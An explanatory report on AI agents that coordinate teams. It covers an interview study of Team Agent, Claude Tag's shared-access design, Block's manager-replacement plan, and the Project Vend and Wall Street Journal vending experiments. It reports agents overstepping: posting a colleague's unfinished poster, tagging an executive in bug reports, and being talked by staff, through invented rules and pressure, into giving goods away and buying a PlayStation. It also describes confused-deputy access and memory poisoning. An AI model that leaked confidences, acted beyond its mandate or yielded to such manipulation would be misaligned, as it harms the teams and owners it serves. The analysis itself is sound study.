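The interviewers asked each person for one occasion when the agent had helped the team and one when it had harmed the team. The answers are useful for learning how things go wrong, but they are a poor measure of how often, because even a delighted user had to think of a failure. With only 17 people, the study may also have missed some problems. If a problem affected 10% of all users, a random sample of 17 would include nobody affected about 17% of the time ($0.9^{17}$). This sample was not random and came from a company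 whose staff are unusually keen to try new AI. It included nobody who worked in sales, law or human resources. Engineers on one team mostly want the same thing, so we can learn little from the study about disputes between rivals such as Sales and Security.

Logs of the 41,000 turns could provide some of the missing frequencies, such as how often people told the agent to stop. Qadri and colleagues leave that analysis to future research.

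### One habit, praised and resented

One participant had posted a design document in the team's chat, where it got lost among other messages. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent replied with that one, and the lead approved it. The lead had been in the same chat all along, so the only problem was that the document had not reached the person who had to approve it.

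The agent also found a software bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel of 1,500 people, it encouraged two colleagues who were dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread. Small interventions like this can save a lot of time. If a third of the members spend five seconds on each message, a single message takes up about 40 minutes of the company's time.

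In another chat, the agent responded to a long back-and-forth by suggesting a meeting, and a participant appreciated it. Elsewhere, it made a similar suggestion to people who were enjoying a lively debate, and one of them said they were doing fine in the chat. Another participant pointed out that once the agent proposes a meeting, somebody has to turn it down, which is awkward when neither colleague wanted to meet.

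Qadri and colleagues think that the agent could follow the outward pattern of a conversation, such as the number of messages, but not what it meant to the people in it. A stuck discussion and a productive one look alike from the outside. A better model might tell them apart more often, but a company doesn't have to wait for one. The agent could offer to find a meeting time and drop the matter if nobody replies, instead of booking a meeting that stands unless someone objects. Then nobody would have to refuse an invitation.

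### Stale files, a tagged vice president and an unfinished poster

Team Agent treated every file in a team's shared folder as equally current. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. When two drafts of a document differed, it reported a contradiction instead of recognizing a revision. One morning, developers arrived to notifications about a batch of its comments and lost working time dealing with them. It also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or opened.

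More access would not have prevented this, because people remember that a plan was abandoned or that a colleague wrote something as a thought experiment, but seldom note it on the file. A company could ask owners to mark each document as a draft, agreed or out of date, though staff who have never done this for one another may not do it for an agent. Document software is designed for changes made by people who can explain them, so Qadri and colleagues also want separate permissions for agents, visible marks on whatever an agent does, and an easy way to undo its edits.

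The agent also tagged one team's vice president in 16 bug reports. Qadri and colleagues attribute this to the agent confusing a person's position in the organization with their role in the work. The vice president was part of the team, but fixing bugs was not part of the job. A list of everyone's rank, like the one Muses-Bench gives its models, might not have helped, because it would have marked the vice president as the most important person available. The agent needed a list of who was responsible for which part of the software.

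The unfinished poster was in a team folder that the agent could open. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, its author said that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. This breached contextual integrity, and the author's reply should have warned the agent, since it implied that they hadn't shown the poster yet.

### When colleagues stop answering

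In the least visible failure, colleagues stopped answering one participant's requests for help in the team chat once Team Agent had reacted in the thread. They assumed that someone was handling the problem, but the participant said the agent was "not helping me at all". Another participant noticed a similar confusion over emoji. Colleagues use a thumbs-up to show that they have seen a request or dealt with it, so an emoji from the agent can look like a promise to handle the request.

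An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose six colleagues each have a 30% chance of answering a call for help, so at least one answers 88% of the time ($1 - 0.7^6$). If a reply from the agent halves each person's chance to 15%, a colleague answers only 62% of the time. The agent would then have to solve about 69% of the problems by itself to make up for the lost answers, assuming it is no better at the problems colleagues would have missed.

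The participant's account is one person's impression, but SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment with a related finding. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, gave 33 groups of students about 18 minutes in a shared chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, one of the three members was an AI with the persona of a fellow student. The AI talked more than anyone else in its group and contributed the least new information. From the start, the two humans in these groups were less responsive to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now old model, and students in an 18-minute exercise are not an established team. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent can reduce the conversation between people without giving them anything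 useful in return.

### Who may instruct the agent, and whom it may instruct

The participant who compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people giving it orders had also asked it to respond less often. The agent agreed, but the participant did not know where in its memory the change had gone. In the lab, if Security asks for fewer reminders and the agent stops sending them to everyone, Sales may miss a deadline without knowing that anything changed. A public list of standing instructions, with the name of the person who gave each one, would at least let the other teams object.

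An engineering lead told the agent to stop talking in a channel the whole team could see. The agent replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer to get such feedback that way. The lead was impressed and showed the reply to the group, and one participant concluded that the agent had feelings. A simpler reading is that nobody had settled whether the lead was giving an order or criticizing a colleague. The paper doesn't record whether the agent stopped talking.

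Participants also disagreed about how much authority the agent should have over them. Two reported that people dislike taking direction from an agent, and one used the word "babysat". Both still wanted an agent that would correct people, so the dislike they reported was mostly other people's. One had been glad when Team Agent pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the other thought the agent should challenge nonsense, as a good program manager does.

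Participants' own objections were to the agent making judgments about a person. One participant said that feedback was a manager's job and should never come from an agent. Another welcomed career advice from senior colleagues but would "really really dislike" getting it from software. A manager took the opposite view and could imagine the agent speaking up when the manager behaved badly in the chat and nobody else dared to.

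Unlike the staff who raised these objections, the warehouse workers at Alibaba rated software as fairer than a human distributor, but their software only handed out lists and never commented on their behavior. Staff may accept an agent that holds them to a plan they have already agreed to, but resist the same agent when it judges their conduct. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish this, but the two functions are easy to separate, and a company could install the lab agent without the coaching.

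### The retreat to other channels

Several participants felt watched, and one said the agent was like "big brother". Qadri and colleagues point out that it gathered and stored data much as the company's existing email and chat systems did. They attribute the discomfort to the agent's active part in the conversation and its persona as a colleague. This is probably right, but it doesn't mean participants misunderstood the agent. Unlike an email server, Team Agent wrote to someone to complain about the mood of a sarcastic joke. One participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid another complaint.

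Some people moved their conversations elsewhere. One participant reported moving discussions about hiring to a chat without the agent, and another set up private chats mainly to keep some independence. A third suspected that their team was using its main chat less. The researchers did not check this, although they could have compared the number of messages between humans before and after the team started using the agent. Participants had used it for between a week and five months, so teams that started later might have served as a comparison group.

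The retreat to private chats hampers a coordinating agent more than the number of missing messages suggests, because people move sensitive matters there first. Suppose Security and Product discuss a flaw in the prototype in a private chat. The lab agent then sees only cheerful messages from Sales about the customer's visit, and reasonably concludes that nobody else needs the week in March. Qadri and colleagues suggest that teams agree openly on spaces where no agent takes part. If the agreement is open, the company can also tell the agent that such spaces exist, so that it asks before treating silence as consent.

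### What the agent should do with a confidence

People also told Team Agent things in one-on-one conversations. The developers kept these strictly separate from the team's chat, so that nothing said in private could influence what the agent did there. This protected confidences but made the agent less useful to some participants. One explained that a good program manager hears things in private and quietly acts on them. People want to tell the agent about a problem without telling the team, and still have it plan around the problem.

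The separation did not cover chats that shared one copy of the agent. One participant worried that something the agent had learned in a chat of 20 people would appear in a chat of 1,500. Another wanted it to follow the leads' private chat and use discretion about what it repeated. But people find that discretion hard too, as one participant observed of the engineers. Gupta and colleagues' benchmark labels who may see each fact. Human annotators agreed with 80.6% of the labels, but a rule with that much agreement among colleagues would still cause plenty of complaints.

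The same benchmark gives an idea of what separation costs. It compares the single agent that sees everything with an arrangement in which each colleague's information stays with that colleague's own agent, and a coordinator passes questions and answers between them. These are the results in percent, with a strong instruction to protect privacy in both cases:

| Model and arrangement | Needed facts found | Correct decisions | Improper facts included |
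|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent sees all | 98.7 | 83.3 | 40.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, separate information | 82.9 | 71.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent sees all | 90.6 | 76.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, separate information | 78.4 | 33.7 | 15.6 |

With Claude Fable 5.1, separation more than halved the share of improper facts and lowered correct decisions by 12 points. With GPT-6 Astra, it lowered correct decisions by 43 points and hardly improved privacy. The loss in correct decisions therefore depends heavily on the model. Team Agent's separation was stricter than the one in this test, where an agent could still pass on a fact if the coordinator asked for it. But Team Agent could always read the group chat, which may have held most of what it needed.

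A compromise is to let people set conditions on how the agent uses what they tell it. An engineer could, for example, let it plan around her absence without giving the reason. That works for a medical appointment because people are unavailable for many reasons, so colleagues learn almost nothing from a gap in her calendar.

It works less well for a rare and important secret. Suppose Security finds a serious flaw in one week out of 20 and privately tells the agent, which then always postpones the customer's visit. In the other weeks, suppose the agent postpones a visit one time in 20 for ordinary reasons. If Sales knows these habits and sees the visit move, the probability of a flaw rises from 5% to about 51%. The agent has kept its promise not to mention the flaw, but Sales can still make a good guess. Human program managers face the same problem, and some invent an excuse, which a company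 should not want its agent to learn to do. The agent would do better to ask Security whether it may act on such a secret at all.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Qadri and colleagues recommend that an agent start with narrow limits and get more freedom to act unasked as it proves itself. The idea came from participants, several of whom compared Team Agent with a junior employee who gets easy tasks first. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one of them said. Some teams had already set their own limits. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it only low-stakes tasks inside the team's chat, where mistakes were easy to correct.

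The argument for this is that early failures make an agent less useful. One participant began to ignore the agent after learning not to trust it, and improving an agent doesn't win back people who ignore it. Another had to watch its every action, which took up the time it was supposed to save. But Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the same unrestrained initiative produced the agent's best work, including finding obscure bugs. A probationary agent allowed only to answer questions would not have looked for them.

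The comparison with a junior employee also has a weakness. A person who handles easy tasks well can usually handle slightly harder ones. One participant observed that Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination that is rare in people. Because the agent's success at one kind of work is poor evidence of how it will do at another, teams would have to judge separately for each kind whether its record justifies more autonomy.

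Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, work out such a scheme. They work at Pheo, a company with an interest in selling the idea. Their agent begins each skill by only observing. It then writes drafts that a human reviews in full, next proposes actions that need approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The main test for promotion to the later stages is the share of recent outputs that a human had to correct:

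$$\rho = \frac{\text{outputs that needed correction}}{\text{all outputs in the batch}}$$

For an agent to be promoted, this share must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person must authorize the promotion. If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, the outputs must also pass it. The agent is demoted automatically when corrections become too frequent. Under a literal reading of the rule, an agent that made no mistakes from the start would never be promoted, because its share could not fall below zero, so a company would want to amend the rule.

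Weber and Taneja warn that corrections may also become rare because the reviewer has stopped checking. The agent would then have real authority before it gained the formal right to act alone. They recommend monitoring reviewers, including periodically checking them with planted cases. Their own trial, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge, measured output quality but did not test whether the rule promotes agents at the right time.

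Data on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, fit the idea that people extend trust gradually. New users let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The reasons may include growing trust, more ambitious tasks, a better product and, for some users, fatigue with approving each step.

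People can also trust an agent before it has earned that trust. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workers considering AI clones of managers said they would be more comfortable with a clone if they already trusted the manager behind it, though they thought this trust would be fragile. Something similar may explain why participants who felt they had a say in adopting Team Agent were more patient with its mistakes, while one who felt it was "thrust upon us" objected to nearly everything it did unasked. But finding an agent useful may also lead people to feel that they chose it. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams consent before an agent joins them. This is harder for a coordinator than for an assistant, because if Product declines, the agent can't manage a lab that Product shares with Sales and Security.

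Earned autonomy suits frequent, minor jobs best. An agent that makes 50 bookings in a row without a correction could still have an error rate of almost 6%, but a busy lab might produce that many bookings in a few weeks. Serious disputes between teams are much rarer, so the company will probably have replaced the model several times before the agent has settled 50 of them.

Weber and Taneja assume that one professional directs and corrects the agent. The lab agent serves three teams, and in a dispute each has a reason to correct it in its own favor. If Sales corrects every booking that goes to Security, the agent will lose autonomy for being impartial, and it could regain that autonomy by giving in to whoever complains most. The corrections that count toward promotion would have to come from someone outside the three teams, such as the head of operations.

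## Claude Tag: how a product sold to companies settles access and authority

A company that buys a coordinator agent also adopts the vendor's decisions about who may instruct it. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released as a beta in June 2026, puts one agent in a Slack channel and lets everyone there direct it. The product was still in beta in early December, and Anthropic had changed several of the product's rules since the summer.

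### From a tag to a posted result

Anthropic illustrates the process with a channel of 19 people preparing a launch. At 9:02, Jordan types "@Claude" and asks what is still open. Claude starts a session in the thread under Jordan's message and works in a sandbox, a temporary computing environment isolated from other systems. It reads 14 other threads and the launch plan, and tracks its progress on a checklist. At 9:06, Sam replies in the thread and also asks for vendor quotes. Claude adds them without checking with Jordan. Two minutes later it posts the result, which lists three open items, the oldest of which is waiting for the legal department.

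The launch plan is in Google Drive, outside the sandbox. To read it, Claude sends a request through Anthropic's Agent Proxy, which blocks any destination the company's settings don't allow. If the destination is allowed, the proxy attaches the key that the other system requires. The model never receives the key, so nobody can trick it into revealing it. Somebody could still trick the model into misusing its access, because the proxy applies the channel's rules but doesn't check whether this person should have made the request.

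The software discards the sandbox a few minutes after Claude finishes, but a later reply in the thread starts a new one to continue the work. Claude also keeps notes on each channel. In a public channel, it can save more general notes, which it reads in every channel of the company's Slack workspace. Notes it saves in a private channel stay there. Anyone in a channel can ask what Claude remembers about the channel and correct or delete an entry.

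In tests in July, the security company Pluto Security saved a harmless fact in one public channel, and Claude repeated it to a different person in another. A false claim could spread the same way. If someone in Sales wrongly tells Claude that the lab reserves March for customers, Claude may later repeat this to a colleague in Product as company policy.

Microsoft's agent for Teams channels is more cautious on this point because a person approves its meeting summaries. That person can catch the false claim about March before the agent repeats it, whereas Claude Tag relies on colleagues to notice a bad note and correct it afterward. But approval takes time, and a busy person may approve a summary without reading it.

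### Why Claude has its own accounts

A personal agent can use its owner's permissions. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains why this doesn't work in a shared channel. When several people steer one task, no single person's permissions are always the right ones, and a scheduled task may run long after the person who requested it has logged off.

In the launch example, if Claude worked with Jordan's permissions, Sam could ask it for files that only Jordan can open. If it switched to Sam's permissions when he replied, it might lose access to the launch plan halfway through the task. Limiting Claude to what everyone in the channel can open would be safer but could leave it with very little. If each of the 19 members could open a random 95% of the company's documents, only about 38% ($0.95^{19}$) would be open to all of them. Real permissions overlap more than this, but adding one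 intern to the channel could still cut off much of what Claude can read for everyone.

Anthropic gives Claude its own accounts, an approach it calls agent identity. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, and in most other systems it uses a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. An administrator puts connections to those systems into an access bundle, which can also contain code repositories and instructions. The company can attach a bundle to its entire Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. According to Anthropic, a channel gets everything attached at any of those levels, and if that includes two keys for the same system, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level.

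Let $C$ be the set of actions that a channel's bundles allow, and $P_i$ the set that person $i$ may take without Claude. What person $i$ can get done through Claude is then

$$A_i = C$$

for everyone in the channel, whatever $P_i$ contains. In June, Anthropic announced plans for an optional extra check that would change this to

$$A_i = C \cap P_i,$$

so that Claude would act only if both the channel and the person asking had permission. In December its documentation still stated that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

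Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) compares this design to older workplace software, such as the bots that install new versions of a program, which also run on their own accounts. Slack's own GitHub integration instead shows each person only what their GitHub account can access. Tenable, a security company, sees an advantage in Anthropic's design because people can't bring their own privileges into the channel and Claude makes changes only in places an administrator chose.

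According to Tenable, connections such as Google Drive reuse the login of whoever set them up. If an administrator connects Drive with her everyday account, Claude may be able to share the contents of her salary letter with anyone in the channel. Connecting Drive through a separate account for Claude avoids this.

### A contractor and a repository he can't open

Suppose the company attaches a bundle to the lab's public channel so that Claude can check whether the prototype's software is ready for testing. The bundle includes the GitHub repository that holds the source code. A contractor who works for Sales then joins the channel. He is a full member of the Slack workspace, but he doesn't have permission to open the repository.

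By default, the contractor can have Claude summarize the code or quote a file. Anthropic acknowledges this case and calls the model "unusual" but necessary for agents that serve a whole team. If the bundle also lets Claude write to the repository, the contractor can ask for a change. Claude then usually opens a draft pull request, a proposal that somebody still has to accept. GitHub lists the Claude app as its author, with a link to the Slack thread. The contractor never gets a key and can't ask in that channel after he leaves it, but he keeps whatever he has copied.

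Anthropic warns administrators that when they attach a bundle to a public channel, the channel's join policy effectively controls access. In most workspaces, anyone can join a public channel. Tenable raised its concerns about the access model with Anthropic on June 30 and got a detailed explanation of the design in less than two and a half hours. Two days later, Anthropic confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Anthropic thus seems to have considered the behavior intended but thought the explanation to administrators might need work. Tenable doesn't call the behavior a flaw either, and advises companies to review bundles and channel membership together. Tenable has an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, which may have softened its tone.

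The Cloud Security Alliance is more critical and describes the design as a confused deputy, the problem that DeputyBench tests for. In its example, a product manager gets Claude to undo a software release, which the manager could not do alone. The Alliance wants the agent to check the requester's own permissions, much as Anthropic's planned extra check would.

That check would stop the contractor from asking about the code, but not from reading the answers. If an engineer asks Claude why the prototype's update system keeps failing, the reply appears in the channel, where the contractor can see it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists this as a separate risk and suggests checking the audience before posting. In a channel like Jordan's, the audience is all 19 people, so a strict audience check brings back the problem of the intern.

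According to Anthropic, companies on its Enterprise plan can already restrict Claude Tag by role. Every built-in role includes access, so the administrator has to give the contractor a custom role without it and make sure that none of his other roles grant it. If the contractor then tags Claude, he gets a private refusal. If he replies in a colleague's thread, Claude can read his message as context but doesn't act on it. In July, Anthropic withheld the text of such replies from Claude, so the contractor has gained a little influence since then. For instance, he could mention a customer's deadline that affects how Claude answers his colleague.

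The restriction also applies everywhere. Anthropic offers no list of who may use Claude in a particular channel, so the company can't block the contractor in the lab channel and still let him use Claude for sales reports. The company would do better to move the repository to a private channel for the people who need it.

If the company instead gives the contractor a Slack guest account, as many companies do for outsiders, Claude by default answers no one in the channel while a guest is there. An administrator can change the setting to "Channel only", which lets guests use Claude too. This setting removes the access that the channel inherited from the workspace but keeps any access attached to the channel itself. In this example, the company attached the repository directly to the lab channel, so "Channel only" would give the contractor the code, even though the setting sounds like a precaution.

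### Anyone can redirect the task

When instructions conflict, Claude Tag lets anyone in the channel redirect a running task by replying in its thread. Anthropic recommends this to users under the heading "Share control". It worked well for Jordan and Sam, who wanted the same report.

In the March dispute, Security might ask Claude to book the lab, and Sales might reply, "Give that week to the customer demo instead." Product could then press the Stop button. All three would be using Claude Tag as Anthropic intends. Claude posts the name of whoever stopped it, which may discourage people from stopping it lightly. But the October version of Anthropic's guide to how sessions work has no rule for contradictory replies. Claude has to use its judgment, as Claude's Constitution suggests it would when the company has given no instructions.

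If Claude simply follows the latest reply, the lab may go to whoever watches the thread longest, because a reply reopens even a finished task. Sales could also start its own thread. Sessions in different threads don't share their working state directly, so the new session would have to find Security's booking in the calendar or the channel's history.

Claude Tag ignores rank unless someone tells it otherwise, so it doesn't use precedence. Its design is closer to scoped authority, except that the channel determines what Claude can do, and everyone in the channel shares that authority equally. A private channel containing only the lab manager and her deputy would work much like scoped authority over the calendar. But the three teams would then have to send their requests to the manager and would lose much of the convenience of a shared agent.

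A company can write the missing rule into the channel's standing instructions, for example that the lab manager settles any conflict over a week. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag*, these instructions outrank the channel's notes, so a colleague shouldn't be able to override the rule by telling Claude to remember something different. However, Anthropic describes the instructions as guidance and warns companies not to rely on them to block actions. Unless an administrator blocks this, any channel member with an account in the company's Claude organization can also edit them, so sales could change the rule before asking for the lab.

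Anthropic has added one exception to shared control. In July, its documentation stated that connectors on a person's own Claude account, such as her calendar or email, never apply in channels. Claude can now use them there with her permission. *Claude Tag*, a reference note, dates the change to September 2026. If the head of Security asks in the channel for a free afternoon in her own calendar, Claude first shows her a prompt that nobody else can see. She can refuse, let Claude go ahead, or choose to approve every result before it posts.

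While Claude works on that request, it should take direction only from her. Anthropic explains that Claude treats other people's replies as information and runs their own requests with the channel's access instead of hers. The software can keep others out of her calendar by restricting access, but whether Claude ignores a colleague's attempt to redirect the task depends partly on how the model behaves. If she lets Claude post without review, an automatic check holds back results that look sensitive, but it doesn't consider whether the other people in the channel are allowed to see the same information. Anthropic could extend the exception to shared resources, so that only the lab manager could redirect a booking.

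### Where control moves

Because everyone in a channel has the same power over a task, the decisions that favor one team over another mostly happen earlier. By default, they belong to these people:

| What someone can change | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| What Claude can reach in a channel | An owner of the company's Claude account, or someone an owner has authorized |
| Standing instructions for one channel | Channel members who also belong to the Claude organization |
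| Claude's notes on the channel | Anyone Claude answers in the channel |
| A running task | Anyone Claude answers in the channel |
| Membership of a public channel | In most workspaces, anyone who wants to join |

The owner may have the most influence without taking part in a dispute. If she connects the customer database but not Security's list of known flaws, Claude will know that a customer is flying in but not why the prototype isn't safe to show. She may have done this only because the database was easier to connect. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can delegate most of this work, including setting up a single channel. If the head of Sales manages the lab channel, he can add repositories, change the keys Claude uses there and edit its instructions.

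Some control over access moves to people who have never thought of themselves as handling permissions. Whoever invites colleagues to a private channel decides who can use its bundle. A company can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as those starting with "inc-" for "incident". Anyone who can rename a channel can then give it that access or take it away.

Ordinary members also have considerable power over the agent, especially to stop it. According to Anthropic, any member can remove Claude from a channel unless the Slack administrator restricts the command, and one member's note that Claude should respond only to direct mentions applies to everyone. A team that expects to lose the lab could therefore remove the coordinator. Pluto Security found that one member could also set up a recurring task with a single request and no approval step.

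Claude can also begin work without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes an August change that lets Claude consider the whole channel instead of one message at a time. In its example, one engineer has a theory about a bug, another has posted the evidence, and Claude connects the two and starts investigating. Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at deciding when to step in, but gives no error rates, so a company can't tell how often it still interrupts. One criterion for stepping in is whether a person would be better suited to respond, which matters because some of Team Agent's users stopped answering a colleague once the agent had reacted.

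### What the logs record

At launch, Anthropic promised administrators "a log of everything that @Claude has done", including who requested each task. Anthropic now says in its documentation that no such log exists, and directs administrators to several partial records instead.

If Claude moves the March booking, the calendar's log records the change under Claude's service account, and someone has to find the Slack thread to learn that Sales asked for it. Pull requests link back to their threads, and recurring tasks show who created them. When Claude posts in another channel, it adds a line naming the person it is posting for. If the request was made in a thread, that is the last person who addressed Claude, so if Security made the request and Sales then changed it, the line names only Sales.

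Administrators can also download a list of Claude's network requests, which Anthropic warns may be incomplete. Pluto Security created an entry on GitHub through Claude and did not find it in the list. Companies on the Enterprise plan can get full transcripts of Claude's sessions, including prompts and tool results, through a separate compliance interface. In July, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, every result also came with a link that anyone in the channel could open to see the full record of the work. By October, Anthropic no longer mentioned this link in its description of the product.

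These records are probably good enough for tracing one suspicious booking, but they are less suited to finding a pattern, such as Claude siding with Sales in two disputes out of three. A company on the cheaper Team plan would have to read the lab's threads and count the outcomes by hand. An Enterprise customer could use transcripts to automate much of that work.

### How Anthropic's own teams use shared agents

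Anthropic, which sells Claude Tag, has published several accounts of its own experience, but none compares its teams with others that worked without a shared agent. At launch, its internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of the product team's code. This shows that the team used it heavily, but not whether they coordinated better.

The first recommendation in Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) is to work in public. Teams make new channels open to the whole company by default and write down their decisions, because an agent can only use information it can read. Anthropic sets a few broad security boundaries around whole workspaces instead of deciding who may see each document. This saves staff many small decisions, but it is easier in a company whose employees build the agent and presumably like it. Team Agent's users, by contrast, moved some conversations to private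 chats.

One engineering team keeps a roster of what each person and agent is responsible for. This resembles scoped authority, although Anthropic describes it as a way to divide work, not to settle disputes. Teams also practice a form of earned autonomy, tracked separately for each type of task. On one team with a large backlog, some agents rated each unclaimed item by complexity and others wrote code for the simple and medium ones. People reviewed every decision at first, then taught the agents which decisions to bring to them. Elsewhere at the company, agents handled 500 bug fixes on their own, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were wrong.

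*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes three employees' work in more detail. In one case, colleagues exchanged more than 15 messages disagreeing about what kind of document a sales representative needed. A product marketer told Claude to write what the representative was asking for, so a human had decided whose wishes to follow before Claude started. Claude had seen only part of the thread, which skewed its draft until she pasted in the rest.

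In another case, Claude compiled a list of 37 product problems that customers had in one week. When the employee asked it to check its work, it found 15 more, so the first list had contained at most 71% of the problems. She estimated that the job would have taken her at least a week, so even an incomplete list may be worth having. But a manager who had stopped at the first list would not have known what was missing. Both of these employees also keep a private channel for working with Claude, despite the company's advice to work in public.

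The third case is the closest to a coordinator with a clear arbitration rule. A company lawyer set up a channel where Claude reviews marketing material before the legal department does. She wrote its instructions, and every Friday Claude proposes changes to them for her approval. Marketers deal with most of Claude's objections themselves, and Claude sends the rest to the right lawyer. Todorova reports that reviews now take 30 minutes instead of a day or more, but notes that such times reflect individual employees' experience. A lab manager could run the calendar the same way, with rules only she can approve. The manager's job would be harder than the lawyer's because giving the March week to Security takes it away from Sales, whereas approving one newsletter doesn't prevent the approval of another.

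## Reports from companies that gave coordination to AI

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, wants AI to coordinate the whole company. Jack Dorsey, who leads Block, and the venture capitalist Roelof Botha explain the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026), arguing that companies have middle managers mainly to pass information up and down, and that AI can now do this instead. In February, a few weeks before they published the essay, Block cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its workforce, according to Payments Dive.

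### Block's plan to replace middle managers

Dorsey and Botha argue that human attention is limited, so one leader can manage only about three to eight people well. A large organization therefore needs layers of managers, and each layer slows down information. With eight people under each manager, a company of 6,000 needs five levels below the chief executive. If AI let each manager handle 20 people, the company would need three.

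Block's staff work remotely, so they record their decisions, designs and problems in writing. AI would use these records to maintain a "world model", an up-to-date picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going. Employees could consult it instead of waiting for a manager to pass on the information. Block would have three roles: specialists, "player-coaches" who help others develop while still doing technical work, and "directly responsible individuals", who might each own one problem for 90 days.

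People would still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and decisions where a mistake could be ruinous. It is less clear who would settle an ordinary conflict. Each directly responsible individual has "full authority" to pull in people from other teams, so two of them could want the same lending engineers in the same week. Dorsey and Botha leave priorities to these individuals but don't explain which of the two would get the engineers. In a conventional company, a manager above both would decide.

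The newsletter Savvy Monk objects that middle managers also made many of the judgment calls the essay reserves for people, in ways that are hard to quantify. The objection is strong because a manager who passes on news of a delay often also decides whose delay matters most. In the plan's favor, relaying news takes up a lot of managers' time, and Savvy Monk agrees that remote work gives Block an unusual advantage. Torniai's *Intelligence Over Hierarchy* calls the plan the most serious rethinking of corporate structure in years, despite some blind spots.

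The essay contains no results. Dorsey and Botha say the change is in its early stages and expect parts of it to break. Botha is also Block's lead independent director, according to People Matters' *Block co-founder Jack Dorsey envisions AI replacing middle management in future workplace*, so he helped write a plan that he would normally question on behalf of shareholders.

The layoffs will make any later results hard to interpret. If revenue stays level after 40% of the staff leave, revenue per employee rises by 67%, even if the AI does nothing useful. How long decisions take, or how often two teams do the same work, would be better measures of coordination. But a smaller company probably has fewer conflicts to resolve anyway, so Block would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of its smaller size.

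### A shop agent under pressure from its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much smaller experiment in more detail. An AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with staff over Slack, while humans approved its purchases and stocked the shelves. The startup Andon Labs built and maintained the system.

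Many colleagues pressed Claudius for favors that came out of the same stock and budget. The same thing happens to an agent that controls a lab calendar. Claudius was not fully a coordinator agent, though, because its customers were not its principals.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what it had paid for each item. It also added a supervising agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After this agent arrived, the shop's concessions changed as follows:

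| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Anthropic doesn't give the dollar amounts behind these changes, so the total cost of concessions could have risen or fallen. For example, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10 a month, the monthly cost would have risen from $400 to $640 when discounts fell by 80% and refunds tripled.

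The supervisor was also lenient. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Seymour Cash, the supervisor, was supposed to impose financial discipline but made a small arithmetic error in one message. It reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

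By the end of the second phase, the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the supervisor. It gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, probably because the two agents had clearly separate roles. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. There was no second shop with the old setup for comparison, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

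During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, an employee told Claudius that an entire part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. A lab agent with several principals could make the same mistake if someone told it that everyone in Product had agreed to give up the March week, so it should count only the approvals it can see.

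### Two newsrooms test the agents

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks, with a starting balance of $1,000. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, refusing, for instance, to buy a PlayStation 5. The newspaper then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

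One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it announced two hours of free goods. When a colleague cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

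At this stage, the reporter writing the story had to approve every purchase, so the reporter seems to have approved the PlayStation. The right to overrule an agent offers little protection when the person with that right would rather see what happens next.

The larger group could have caused trouble even if the agent had been equally firm with everyone, because when there are more attempts, at least one is more likely to succeed, as in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. The Journal's staff also tried much harder than ordinary colleagues would.

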